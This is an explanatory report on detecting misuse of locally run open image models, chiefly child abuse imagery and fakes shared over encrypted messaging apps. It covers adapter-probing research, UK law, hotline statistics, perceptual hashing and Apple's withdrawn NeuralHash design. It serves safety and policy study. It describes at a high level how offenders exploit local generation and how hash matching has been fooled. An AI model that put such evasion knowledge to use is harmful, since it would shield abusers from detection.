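# Monitoring the misuse of open image models in encrypted messaging

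## Local generation, encrypted delivery and what monitoring could mean

Image models produce pictures, usually from a short written description. Some run only on their developers' servers. Midjourney, for example, can refuse a user's request, keep a record of it or close the account. Other developers publish their models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine what a model draws. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's involvement. Artists, researchers and hobbyists rely on them, but some people also use them to make sexual images of children, sexual images of adults who never consented, and fake news photographs.

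Several of the biggest messaging apps use end-to-end encryption (E2EE), in which only the sender's and recipients' devices hold the keys that unlock a message, so the company that carries the message cannot read it. An image made on a private computer and sent through such an app can reach hundreds of people without passing any point where a company, a regulator or a researcher could look at it. Child-protection bodies, police, fact-checkers and cryptographers disagree about what anyone should do about that, partly because people use the word "monitoring" for several different jobs.

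### One image, from download to group chat

Suppose a man wants a fake photograph of his town's mayor in handcuffs. He downloads an open-weight image model from a public hosting site, and perhaps an adapter, a small add-on file that tunes the model towards a particular subject or style. The host can tell that somebody downloaded the files, and possibly from which account, but not what he will do with them, since the same files have many harmless uses.

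He then runs the model on his own computer. Local generation matters for oversight because no service logs the request or the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, regards this as the main attraction for offenders. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it reports that they favour open models (which it calls "open-source") because the models run locally, accept any request and come with no meaningful moderation. The foundation's analysts also saw offenders on some dark-web forums warn one another against cloud services, for fear that a company's records could identify them. This is decent evidence that provider logging deters careful offenders, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because the same analysts find plenty of generated abuse material on the ordinary web, some of it from commercial apps and chatbots.

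Some image generators write the names of the model and adapters they used into the picture's metadata. People can remove this information, so its absence doesn't show whether a picture was generated.

Next the man opens WhatsApp and sends the picture to a residents' group with 200 members. Until the app encrypts the picture, it is still readable data on his phone. Apps already do some work at this point. When a user shares a link on WhatsApp, the phone fetches the page's title and thumbnail before it encrypts the message. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) uses this example to argue that a check for abuse images could happen at the same point. Such checks on the user's own device are called client-side scanning.

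The phone then encrypts the picture, and WhatsApp's servers pass along data that WhatsApp cannot read. WhatsApp acknowledges that it still knows the group's name, description, profile picture and members' phone numbers, and it uses these to ban groups that it believes share child abuse material. When the message arrives, 200 phones decrypt it, and any member can view, save, report or forward the picture. If one of them posts it to Instagram, a company can see it again.

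Only the maker and the group could see the picture. Everyone else along the route had circumstantial facts, such as a download, a phone number or a group name.

### Which apps encrypt

Whether the route goes dark at all depends on the app. In December 2026 the position for six widely used services is this:

| Service | One-to-one chats | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | E2EE by default | E2EE by default |
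| Signal | E2EE by default | E2EE by default |
| iMessage | E2EE by default | E2EE by default |
| Messenger | E2EE by default | Not at the 2023 launch; planned for later |
| Instagram | No E2EE since 8 May 2026 | No E2EE |
| Telegram | Only in "Secret Chats" | No E2EE |

WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, and users don't need to turn it on, according to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*. But WhatsApp does not count a chat with a business as end-to-end encrypted if the business has Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, store or answer its customer messages. Anything a person sends to Meta AI, the assistant inside the app, also goes to Meta, including requests made in a group chat.

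Signal and iMessage also encrypt by default, according to BGR's *Facebook Messenger finally got default end-to-end encryption*. iMessage works only between Apple devices, but encryption has begun to reach conversations between iPhones and Android phones over RCS, the successor to SMS texting, as Klosowski (2026) reported in May in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*.

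Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. In *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), it warned that the change would take months to reach its more than one billion users. The change applied at first to one-to-one chats and calls, with groups and Instagram to follow, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Meta's current promise, in *Connect with confidence*, covers "personal messages", which excludes messages to businesses, to Meta AI and in public-facing features such as channels.

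Not all private messaging is moving toward encryption. Instagram had offered optional encrypted chats since 2023, but Meta withdrew the option on 8 May 2026. MacRumors' *PSA* (2026) noted that the company could then potentially read every direct message on the service. Meta said it removed the feature because very few people had opted in. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* argues that low uptake was predictable because the feature was optional and available only in some regions, which seems right. Gioino's *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026) reports that TikTok will not offer encrypted messages either.

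Telegram causes the most confusion because many people think of it as the secure app. Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* describes two layers of encryption. Ordinary "cloud chats" use client-server encryption, which protects a message between the phone and Telegram's servers but leaves Telegram able to read it. Only Secret Chats, which users must choose, get E2EE. In March 2022, EFF (2022) had to amend its guide to make clear that Telegram's groups and channels lack E2EE. Groups and channels matter most here because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024), a channel can push content to millions of readers and a public group can hold thousands of people.

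Telegram can therefore see the picture of the mayor if someone posts it in a Telegram group, though it may not look. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, networks on Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of South Korean pupils, students and soldiers in 2024, across more than 200 schools, universities and military units. The networks' size suggests that they used ordinary groups and channels, in which case E2EE did not hide them from the company.

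Where E2EE applies, it protects messages only if each phone holds the right keys. An operator could read later messages if it secretly gave the sender its own key instead of the recipient's. WhatsApp users can rule this out by comparing a 60-digit code with their contact. WhatsApp and Messenger also keep an auditable public record of keys so that phones can check them automatically. On Messenger, the automatic check covers one-to-one chats, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025).

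### Measuring, stopping and identifying

Before Meta encrypted Messenger, it compared the pictures people sent with a list of digital fingerprints of verified abuse images. When a picture matched, Meta could remove it and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse, which passed the report to the police. The number of reports also gave a rough measure of how much abuse material was circulating. Encryption ended the removal, reporting and measurement, and most of the proposed substitutes restore only one of these, so it helps to consider them separately.

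Measuring how much misuse circulates doesn't require identifying anyone, and sometimes doesn't require access to messages. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, used a survey of children to find that images of at least 1.2 million children had been manipulated into sexual deepfakes within a year. Such a survey cannot establish whether the images came from a local model or an online service, or which app delivered them.

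Counts that depend on detection are harder to interpret. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, reports of child abuse material fell by around 40%, or 6.9 million, in a single year after Messenger's change. The foundation attributes the fall to reduced detection and sees no evidence that abuse itself fell. That is the most plausible explanation, but changes in how companies group or file reports can also change the total, so the whole drop should not be treated as a measure of what encryption hides. The foundation also cites a 2020 study that found over 100 instances of child abuse material in 29 WhatsApp groups. The study shows that such groups exist, but its sample is too small to show how common they are among the many millions of groups on WhatsApp.

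Stopping means preventing a particular image from reaching anyone, or from spreading further. It requires a decision about one file at one moment and need not produce a count or a suspect. The clearest example is upload prevention, which the foundation wants encrypted services to adopt. The phone compares a picture with the list of verified abuse images before encrypting it, and blocks the upload if it finds a match. As proposed, the system reports nothing, so neither the police nor anyone trying to measure the problem would learn about blocked uploads.

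Identifying means connecting an image with a person, usually whoever made or sent it. The old system did this for the police, and governments worry most about losing it. Company reports contributed to more than 800 arrests and the safeguarding of about 1,200 children in the UK every month, according to the UK government's *End-to-end encryption and child safety* (2023). The guidance credits these figures to social media companies in one passage and to Meta alone in another, and "contributed to" is vague, so they are best taken as an order of magnitude. The guidance also cited NCMEC's forecast that encryption could eliminate up to 70% of Meta's referrals. That forecast assumed that Instagram would be encrypted by default, as Messenger was, but it was not.

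Local generation makes identification even harder, because no company has a record of who asked for the picture, so investigators have to rely on evidence of its delivery. WhatsApp keeps no general log of who messages whom, but it can look at an account's contacts once it has found a problem, and it answers valid legal orders for that information.

Investigators of child abuse images may need to find the child shown in them. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that analysts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. An investigator without that knowledge may spend days searching for a child who does not exist, or may dismiss a photograph of a real child in danger as synthetic.

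### Why the kind of image matters

The three jobs are quite different depending on what the picture shows, mainly because the law and common decency let different people look at different pictures.

Whether generated images count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends on the law, and in the UK they do. Making, possessing and distributing these images are all crimes there, whether they are photographs, photorealistic fakes or, under a 2009 statute, drawings and cartoons. An ordinary researcher therefore cannot lawfully collect a sample, and a member of a group chat cannot lawfully forward a picture to someone who might investigate. That person can tell the police, or a hotline authorised to receive and assess such reports, where the picture appeared. But hotlines work largely from web addresses, and a picture in an encrypted chat does not have one. Very few hotlines, among them the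 Internet Watch Foundation, may search for such material on their own initiative.

Intimate image abuse means making or sharing sexual images of a person, including generated ones, without that person's consent. For adults, consent separates abuse from lawful pornography, and the picture doesn't show whether the person consented. The person depicted knows, so remedies tend to begin with a complaint from the victim. But she first has to learn that the picture exists, and the people in the group where it circulates may deliberately hide it from her.

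These categories overlap when the victims are minors. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys put their photographs through "nudifying" apps. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that 11 boys helped make the images or share them on WhatsApp and Telegram. Police could treat the images as child abuse material, and the girls felt humiliated by people they knew. Although WhatsApp is encrypted and Telegram largely is not, the images on both came to light because the girls spoke up.

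Deceptive political or news images, like the one of the mayor, are generally lawful to possess and to show to others. A resident who doubts the picture can forward it to a tipline, an account that fact-checkers run to receive suspicious messages, and the fact-checkers can examine it, publish a correction and keep a copy for comparison. Encryption does not prevent this, because any recipient can share what they have received. Judging whether an image is deceptive is harder, because the same picture might be a lie with one caption and a joke with another, and software that examines only the pixels cannot tell which. Few people would want an app to block such a picture automatically, or the police to trace everybody who passed it on.

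An argument that works for one kind of image may fail for another. Tiplines are not an answer to CSAM, and a blocking system that many people would accept for CSAM looks like censorship when applied to political images.

### Known and new images

To detect a known image, meaning one that reviewers have already verified and whose fingerprint is on a list, software only has to recognise a copy. A new image is on no list, so a person or a program has to judge what it shows.

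An image generator can produce a new picture each time it runs, and it can rework an old abuse image into a new one. A list of known abuse images grows only as fast as people can verify its entries, and at the Internet Watch Foundation at least two reviewers check each file. As more of the circulating material comes from generators, a larger share of it will not be on any list when someone first sends it.

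Once a hotline has verified a generated abuse picture, or a fact-checker has debunked a fake picture of the mayor's arrest, they can add it to a list that software uses to recognise later copies. These lists remain useful where the same pictures circulate for years. They help much less when a boy makes an image of a classmate, which may pass between thirty phones in an afternoon and never reach anyone who keeps a list.

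## What can be seen before an image enters a chat

An image that is on no list still comes from a model that somebody built and published. A developer chose the training images and decided to release the parameters, and a hosting site stored the files and distributed copies. Either could check for problems before anyone generated an image, and legislators can make it a crime to build or distribute the worst tools. None of this requires reading anyone's messages. But at this stage people can only examine the tool, and most image tools have mostly harmless uses.

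### Training data and the decision to release

Developers train image models on huge collections of captioned pictures, which they can clean before training. They can find known abuse images by comparing each picture with a hash list, the kind of fingerprint list that Meta once used on Messenger. The Internet Watch Foundation says in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) that its own list has more than 3 million entries and that it wants developers to make this check.

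Another proposal is to remove every picture of a child from the training data, on the theory that a model trained without such pictures can't draw a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in two sets of captioned pictures. Some methods searched the captions for keywords, some asked an AI model about the picture, and some estimated age from faces. The best method found 94% of the children. At that rate, it would miss 3 million pictures of children in a collection of a billion pictures if 5% of them showed a child.

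*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested whether the few pictures of children that remain in training data after filtering matter. The researchers couldn't lawfully test for abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. Even when only a small percentage of the pictures of children remained, a persistent user could get the substitute picture with only a few more attempts. A child in glasses is an ordinary subject, so the result may not carry over exactly to abuse images. Still, it suggests that filtering slows a determined person very little, while making the model worse for legitimate uses such as illustrating a school textbook.

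Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can remove the developer's checks on requests, so developers have also tried changing the model's parameters before release, through further training that aims to make it forget a concept. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, regard this "concept unlearning" as promising but cite several studies that found weaknesses in it. People can also keep using an older model after a safer one is released, because the older files still work.

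### What an adapter does and what a host can check

People who want a model to draw something particular usually download a general model and add an adapter rather than train a model from scratch. A model's parameters are large tables of numbers, and an adapter is a set of small corrections that the software adds to those tables when it loads the model. If $W$ is one of the tables, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, an adapter of thickness 16 stores 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Hobbyists make adapters for a drawing style, a car, a cartoon character or a face.

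Offenders use the same technique. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that some make models to target particular children, including known victims, and that the small files are easy to exchange.

Sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face store general models and adapters for anyone to download. Their staff can look at a file's name and description, the sample pictures posted with it, the uploader's account, complaints from users, and the training details in many of the files. Suriyakumar and colleagues sorted more than 1,000 CivitAI adapters into ordinary and pornographic ones using the files' metadata, an automatic nudity check on the sample pictures, and users' flags. But uploaders control most of these clues, so they work best when uploaders are open about what they are offering.

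A host could then test an adapter by generating images with it and looking at them. This is slow for a site with a large catalogue (CivitAI reports that its users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month). In the United States and several other countries, attempting to generate CSAM is also an offence whatever the purpose, so hosts there can't lawfully run this test on the adapters that should worry them most.

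According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, CivitAI in practice relies on users and outside organizations to report harmful models. It applies a form of concept unlearning to the image generator on its own website, but this does not change the model files that people download. The American child-safety nonprofit Thorn (2025) asks hosts to vet models before publishing them and to remove older ones built to produce CSAM or to "nudify" pictures of children.

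Vetting adapters would do little about the fake image of the mayor's arrest, because an adapter that draws the mayor's face well is as useful to a satirist or a newspaper cartoonist as it is to someone trying to deceive people.

### Testing a model without making pictures

Ashia Wilson and her graduate student Vinith Suriyakumar, at MIT, worked with colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn on a test that a host could lawfully run. The test examines what happens inside the model and stops before an image is produced.

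Models of this kind start from random noise, like the static on an old television, and remove it over a series of steps until a picture remains. The researchers load the adapter, feed in noise with no description of a picture, and let the model go through its steps. At each step they record the numbers at chosen points inside the network. They never convert the result into an image. They then average the recordings over all the steps and over many samples of noise:

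$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H^{(t)}$ is the set of numbers recorded at step $t$. The result, $\Phi$, is a list of numbers that serves as the adapter's signature and has the same length for adapters of any size. The researchers compute signatures for adapters whose purpose they already know, then train a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. They call the method Gaussian probing, after the type of noise.

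There is decent reason to expect this to work, because an adapter makes a small change to the model, which shifts the model's internal numbers roughly in proportion. Adapters that push a model towards similar content should therefore shift those numbers in similar directions.

The researchers first tested the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, using three open-weight models with between 860 million and 12 billion parameters. The method separated the two groups well, even when the test adapters came from picture collections not used to train the classifier. A cruder method that uses only the numbers in the adapter file sometimes did better on that test. But on two of the three models, it could also tell two collections of ordinary pictures apart, so it had probably learned to recognise particular collections as well as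 pornography.

This matters once people try to fool the test. The researchers altered the CivitAI adapters without changing their behaviour, then ran both methods again. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random pornographic adapter above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cruder method fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This result is encouraging, but the researchers tried only one simple kind of tampering, and an opponent who studied the method might find a more effective kind.

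For the real target, the researchers needed adapters that specialise in CSAM. Only authorised bodies held these, and the researchers handled no abuse images. The researchers compared the CSAM adapters with about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic adapters from CivitAI.

| Base model | CSAM adapters in the test | CSAM adapters flagged | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | Under 1% |
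| Middle | 34 | 34 | Under 1% |
| Largest | 74 | 74 | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2–4% of the adult pornography adapters as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues think some of these flags may be correct, because nobody knows exactly which pictures the adapters' makers used.

A perfect score on 18 adapters is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that missed 15% of such adapters would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, the miss rate for the largest model, which had 74 adapters, could be about 4%. Because of limits on computing and security, the researchers ran that model on only 4 samples of noise, compared with 512 for the other two, so its false alarms might fall with more samples.

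A bigger worry is that the CSAM adapters and the comparison adapters came from different places, so the classifier may have partly learned the habits of the people who made each group. The controlled tests are somewhat reassuring, since on two of the three models Gaussian probing responded much more to content than to the particular collection. On the middle-sized model it seemed to respond to both. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results only as evidence that the groups are separable in the data they had, and they don't claim near-perfect detection in deployment.

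False positives add up on a large site. Suppose a host receives 100,000 adapters in a month and 100 of them specialise in CSAM. If the classifier catches all 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the host has about 2,100 flagged files, of which about one in 21 specialises in CSAM. A moderator can review a flagged photograph by looking at it. For a flagged adapter, the moderator can recheck the description and sample pictures, but can't lawfully generate images to test it. The host could remove all 2,100 files and anger some hobbyists, or pass them to a body with permission to investigate further.

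Even a perfect version of the test would cover only part of the problem. Suriyakumar and colleagues set out to detect adapters trained directly on abuse material, and they acknowledge that models can become harmful in other ways. The test would probably need new examples of CSAM adapters for each new type of base model, and new choices about where in the network to take the recordings. An adapter doesn't show consent any better than a picture does, so a host could use the test to enforce a ban on all pornographic adapters, but not to find the ones that abuse a particular woman.

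### After the download

A host that finds a harmful adapter can delete it, which stops further downloads from its site. It can't delete the copies people already have or stop them from sharing those copies.

Police who lawfully seize a computer can examine what is on it, but by then they usually have a suspect. Since 29 April 2026, officers at the British border have been able to require a scan of a traveller's device, using approved technology, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it holds child abuse images. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, refusing would be the offence of obstruction. The scan is for images, including generated ones, but not for the models that make them.

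### Offences on the tools themselves

The existing British ban on CSAM may not cover someone who has built a model to produce it but has no images that police can find. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two new offences on image generators, one for CSAM and one for fake intimate images, and they differ in ways that matter for locally run models.

| | CSAM generators | Generators of fake intimate images |
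|---|---|---|
| Criminal conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| Which tools | Those "made or adapted" for creating CSAM | Those that a reasonable person would think the accused made or supplied for this use |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not as of late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

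Both offences cover programs, electronic files and online services, so an adapter counts. Only the CSAM offence covers possession, so only that offence would apply to an unused file on a private computer. A person could avoid conviction by proving that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, what the file was, or that somebody sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

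The starting dates have confused people, including lawyers. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a briefing for people who work in youth justice, wrongly predicted in June that possessing a model that can create CSAM would become an offence on 29 June. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister has to appoint the day for that offence in England and Wales, and the official text still listed it as not in force in late August. The authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland decide when their own versions begin. A first batch of measures did begin on 29 June, including the offence on intimate-image generators, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. The Home Office gave police guidance on the generator offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

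The CSAM offence probably doesn't cover general models because, on a natural reading, a developer has not "made or adapted" a model for CSAM just because it can be misused. The offence clearly covers an adapter trained on abuse images. Courts would have to decide harder cases, such as a general model whose training data turns out to contain some abuse images.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an internet service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know that the file was a CSAM generator and promptly removed it on finding out. This rule is reasonable for a site with a huge catalogue, but it gives the site little reason to audit its files, since a host that doesn't know what it stores is protected. An audit might flag 2,100 files, and it would be unclear whether the host then "knew" that any of them were CSAM generators. Because about 2,000 of those flags would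 be mistakes, a court might well decide that a flag alone isn't knowledge, but a cautious company's lawyers may prefer not to take the risk. The offence is therefore more useful for prosecuting makers and owners than for getting hosts to screen what they store.

The defence on intimate-image tools gives developers of borderline apps a stronger reason to build in safeguards and keep records of them. A person accused of making or supplying such a tool can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who had not consented.

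The same statute deals with the testing problem. Since 29 June 2026 ministers have been able to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The protection can cover the offences of making and possessing indecent images of children, and the CSAM generator offence. Testers could investigate whether a tool was made to produce illegal material, or whether an ordinary tool could produce it. Nobody is protected until ministers make the regulations and authorise particular people, and ministers may attach conditions and charge fees.

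The government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, described AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as the likely testers. A developer could then check a model before release, while it can still be changed. An authorised charity could in principle also examine files flagged by a host's audit to confirm whether a suspicious signature reflects actual misuse, a step that Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open. The drawback is that the charity's staff would have to look at whatever the model drew.

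The Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the power to permit testing but wants the law to require an assessment before any AI system goes on sale. It has a point, because developers who volunteer are likely to be the careful ones. But a legal requirement would bind only developers whom a British regulator could reach, and it would not affect models already on people's computers.

### What the hotline counts measure

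People who want to know how much of this material exists usually turn to figures from the Internet Watch Foundation and NCMEC, the American clearinghouse.

In 2025 the foundation's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, according to YJLC's summary of the foundation's report (the foundation's own blog gives 3,440). Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category. The roughly 4,600 still images made up around 1% of the 449,298 that the foundation assessed.

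The hotline's analysts produce those figures by reviewing reports from the public and companies, along with material they find themselves. They judge each item against British law and decide whether it looks generated. An item therefore enters the AI count only if an analyst or informant could reach it and the analyst recognised it as synthetic. Generated images are becoming harder to spot, so some are probably counted as photographs of real abuse. If recognition gets worse fast enough, the AI count could fall while the number of generated images rises.

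The increase in videos is too large to be explained by analysts looking harder. Video generators improved a great deal over that period, which surely contributed to the higher count. It is much less clear that the number of abuse videos in the world grew 265-fold, because a count that starts at 13 depends heavily on what analysts happened to find. One prolific maker or one newly discovered forum could account for hundreds of videos.

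NCMEC's figures are far larger and harder to interpret. It received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. The 2025 total was more than 1.5 million, according to *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an article from MIT's medical engineering institute, IMES. That is more than twenty times the 2024 total.

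NCMEC counts reports, not pictures. One report can include many files, and several reports can concern the same file. Reports can also describe different kinds of events. A chatbot company may report a user who asked for an abuse image and didn't get one, while a social network may report a generated picture that a user posted. A developer that checks its training data against a hash list may report every match, and those matches may be old photographs of real children rather than generated images. These reports are valuable because they concern real victims and stop a model from learning from their abuse, but one developer screening a large collection could file hundreds of thousands of them in a few weeks.

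The headline total of 1.5 million reports doesn't separate those that came from screening from those that concerned generated images people were sharing. The twentyfold rise in one year looks more like a change in who was reporting, and what they were checking, than a twentyfold increase in images in circulation. It should be used as a growth rate only for reports.

Even perfectly labelled counts would be of little use for measuring misuse in encrypted chats. Any count of generated abuse images depends on how many exist, what share of them people who could count them see, and what share of those they recognise as generated. The share seen is modest on the open web and close to zero inside WhatsApp or Signal, apart from what recipients report and what police find on seized phones. If offenders moved from web forums to encrypted groups, the hotlines' counts would fall even if the number of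 images made stayed the same. Something similar happened to reports of all kinds when Meta encrypted Messenger.

The 1% share of synthetic images among abuse images may not hold inside encrypted chats. Hotline analysts see a lot of material from dark-web forums, where enthusiasts show off what their models can do, and this could make the share of generated images they see higher than the share in ordinary chats. But they see very few of the images teenagers make of their classmates, nearly all of which are synthetic, and this lowers the share they see. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger without a sample of the chats themselves, and almost nobody may lawfully collect one for this kind of image.

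## Matching known images on the device

Before an app encrypts a picture, software on the sender's phone can compare it with a list of images that people have already reviewed. Companies have long made this comparison on their own servers. Microsoft, Reddit, Adobe and others have used PhotoDNA, a matching program that the computer scientist Hany Farid helped create. Tech Monitor attributes millions of reports of child abuse images to it. People disagree about whether to move the comparison onto phones and what a phone should do when it finds a match.

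### From a verified image to a match

At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), human reviewers check each image before it goes on the list, and a separate team audits their decisions. These checks are necessary because a mistake on the list would affect every device that uses it.

Software then turns the image into a perceptual hash, which records the broad look of the picture and barely changes if someone resizes it. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it can't recognise a resized copy. PDQ, a method that Facebook uses, shrinks the picture to a small greyscale square and measures how much each of 256 patterns of light and dark contributes to it. The hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, with a 1 for each pattern whose contribution is above the median and a 0 for each one below it.

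To compare two pictures with strings $x$ and $y$, the software counts the positions where they differ:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|x_i-y_i|$$

Two unrelated pictures typically differ at about half the positions, or 128, while a picture and its resized copy differ at only a few. The system's operator decides how many differences still count as a match. Allowing more catches more altered copies, but also matches more pictures that merely look alike. No setting catches every altered copy. Tech Monitor reported that researchers at Imperial College London altered pictures so that five common methods missed them, although the pictures looked the same to a person.

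A match shows that one picture is a copy of another, but the software has no information about what either picture depicts. It would therefore work equally well on a list of political cartoons, which is one reason critics worry about who controls the list.

If the phone finds no match, the app encrypts the picture and sends it as usual. If it finds one, the app could block the picture, warn the sender or the recipient, or report the sender. The same matching software can support any of these policies.

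### Where the list sits

The simplest arrangement stores the whole list of hashes on the phone, so no information about the user's pictures has to leave it. The list is small enough for this, since the IWF's roughly 3 million entries would take up about 96 megabytes if each were a 32-byte PDQ hash. But anyone with a phone could try to extract the list, and offenders could then check which of their pictures were on it.

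Keeping the list of known images on a server protects it better, but the phone then has to query the server about each picture. If the phone sent plain hashes, the company could compare them with hashes of any pictures it chose and learn a good deal about what people were sending.

Private set intersection, a family of methods for this problem, lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. In one simple version, each party scrambles the data with its own secret, and the result is the same whichever goes first. The phone treats the picture's hash as a number, $h$, chooses a secret number $a$, and sends the server $h^a$, using a form of arithmetic that makes it infeasible to recover $h$. The server applies its own secret, $b$, and returns $h^{ab}$. The phone then undoes its own scrambling, which leaves $h^b$.

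The server has also given the phone its list with every entry scrambled by $b$. The phone looks for $h^b$ among the entries. It learns whether its picture is on the list but can't read the other entries, and the server learns nothing about the picture. The server can send only one section of the list to avoid sending millions of entries to every phone, but the phone then has to reveal a little about its hash to request the right section.

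Other versions give the answer to the server instead. The IWF describes a server that can confirm only "match" or "no match" and never sees the file. If the server receives that answer, the company can tell that a particular phone tried to send a listed picture, and the user has to trust the company not to keep that information. A system that promises to block pictures without reporting people should therefore give the answer to the phone alone.

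Private matching also does not work easily with perceptual hashes. The basic method tests whether two numbers are identical, and after scrambling, two hashes that differ at one position look as different as any other two. Engineers can add steps to detect near matches, or design a hash that is usually identical for altered copies.

The IWF also describes splitting the hash list between the phone and a server, so that extracting the phone's portion would expose only part of the list.

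### Apple's 2021 proposal

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find collections of known abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system didn't cover messages, but Apple published an unusually complete account of how private matching on a phone could work.

Apple couldn't create the hashes itself because it doesn't hold abuse images. Apple (2021) planned to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add a picture on its own. It would scramble the list of hashes, ship the same copy to every user inside the operating system, and publish a fingerprint of each version that people could compare with the one on their phones. The drawback was that the hash of a newly verified image would have reached phones only with the next software update.

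When someone uploaded a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. In an example from Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a colour photo and its black-and-white copy have exactly the same NeuralHash, as would a slightly cropped copy. The phone would compare the hash with the scrambled list, but the cryptography would hide the result from the phone. The phone would then put the result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload it with the photo.

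The voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple's server could open the outer layer only if the photo matched the list. To open the inner layer, it also needed enough matches from the same account. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes this as a threshold version of private set intersection.

The threshold relied on secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph. One point on the line reveals nothing, because lines through that point can start at any height. Two points fix the line and therefore the key. A curve of the form

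$$f(x)=s+c_1x+c_2x^2+\dots+c_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

works the same way, except that it takes $t$ points to find the key $s$. Each matching photo would give Apple one point. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count the real matches in an account that was below the threshold.

Apple planned to set the threshold at 30 matching photos. Beyond that, the server could open only the vouchers for the matching photos. Software would check the low-resolution copies inside with a second, independent hash, and Apple's staff would look at any that still matched. If they confirmed abuse images, they would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

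The threshold was there mainly to prevent mistakes. Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and got 3 false matches, and it got none on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. To be cautious, it assumed one false match per million photos, and calculated that with a threshold of 30 the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion. That calculation covers independent accidental matches, but not innocent pictures that someone deliberately makes to match. The second hash and the reviewers were there to catch those.

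A high threshold also lets smaller collections go undetected. Apple would never have been alerted to a person with 20 known abuse images, and its system would not have stopped any of those images from being uploaded. The system was designed to identify collectors and would have been a poor way to stop a single picture from reaching a group chat.

### Why Apple withdrew it

Within days of the announcement, researchers found ways to make different pictures produce the same NeuralHash. Apple replied that the researchers had tested a prototype, but it postponed the launch the following month. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 (CNN, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*, 2022).

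Apple (2023) explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that was about to campaign for the system's return. Its privacy director, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that a tool for finding one kind of content would lead to demands to search for other kinds, including in encrypted messages. He also warned that innocent people could come under suspicion, as had happened to parents elsewhere who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

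In 2021 Apple promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of images. In its letter two years later, it asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political or religious material. Apple didn't argue in the letter that NeuralHash was too inaccurate, so the main change seems to be that it had become less confident that its promise was enough. The example of the babies is a less convincing argument against this design, because a family's own photograph would not be on a list of known images. Software that judges new pictures makes that kind of mistake.

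Farid thought the critics had overreacted. He told Tech Monitor that NeuralHash protected privacy better than scanning on a server did, and that it only found copies of images people had already identified.

### Blocking without a report

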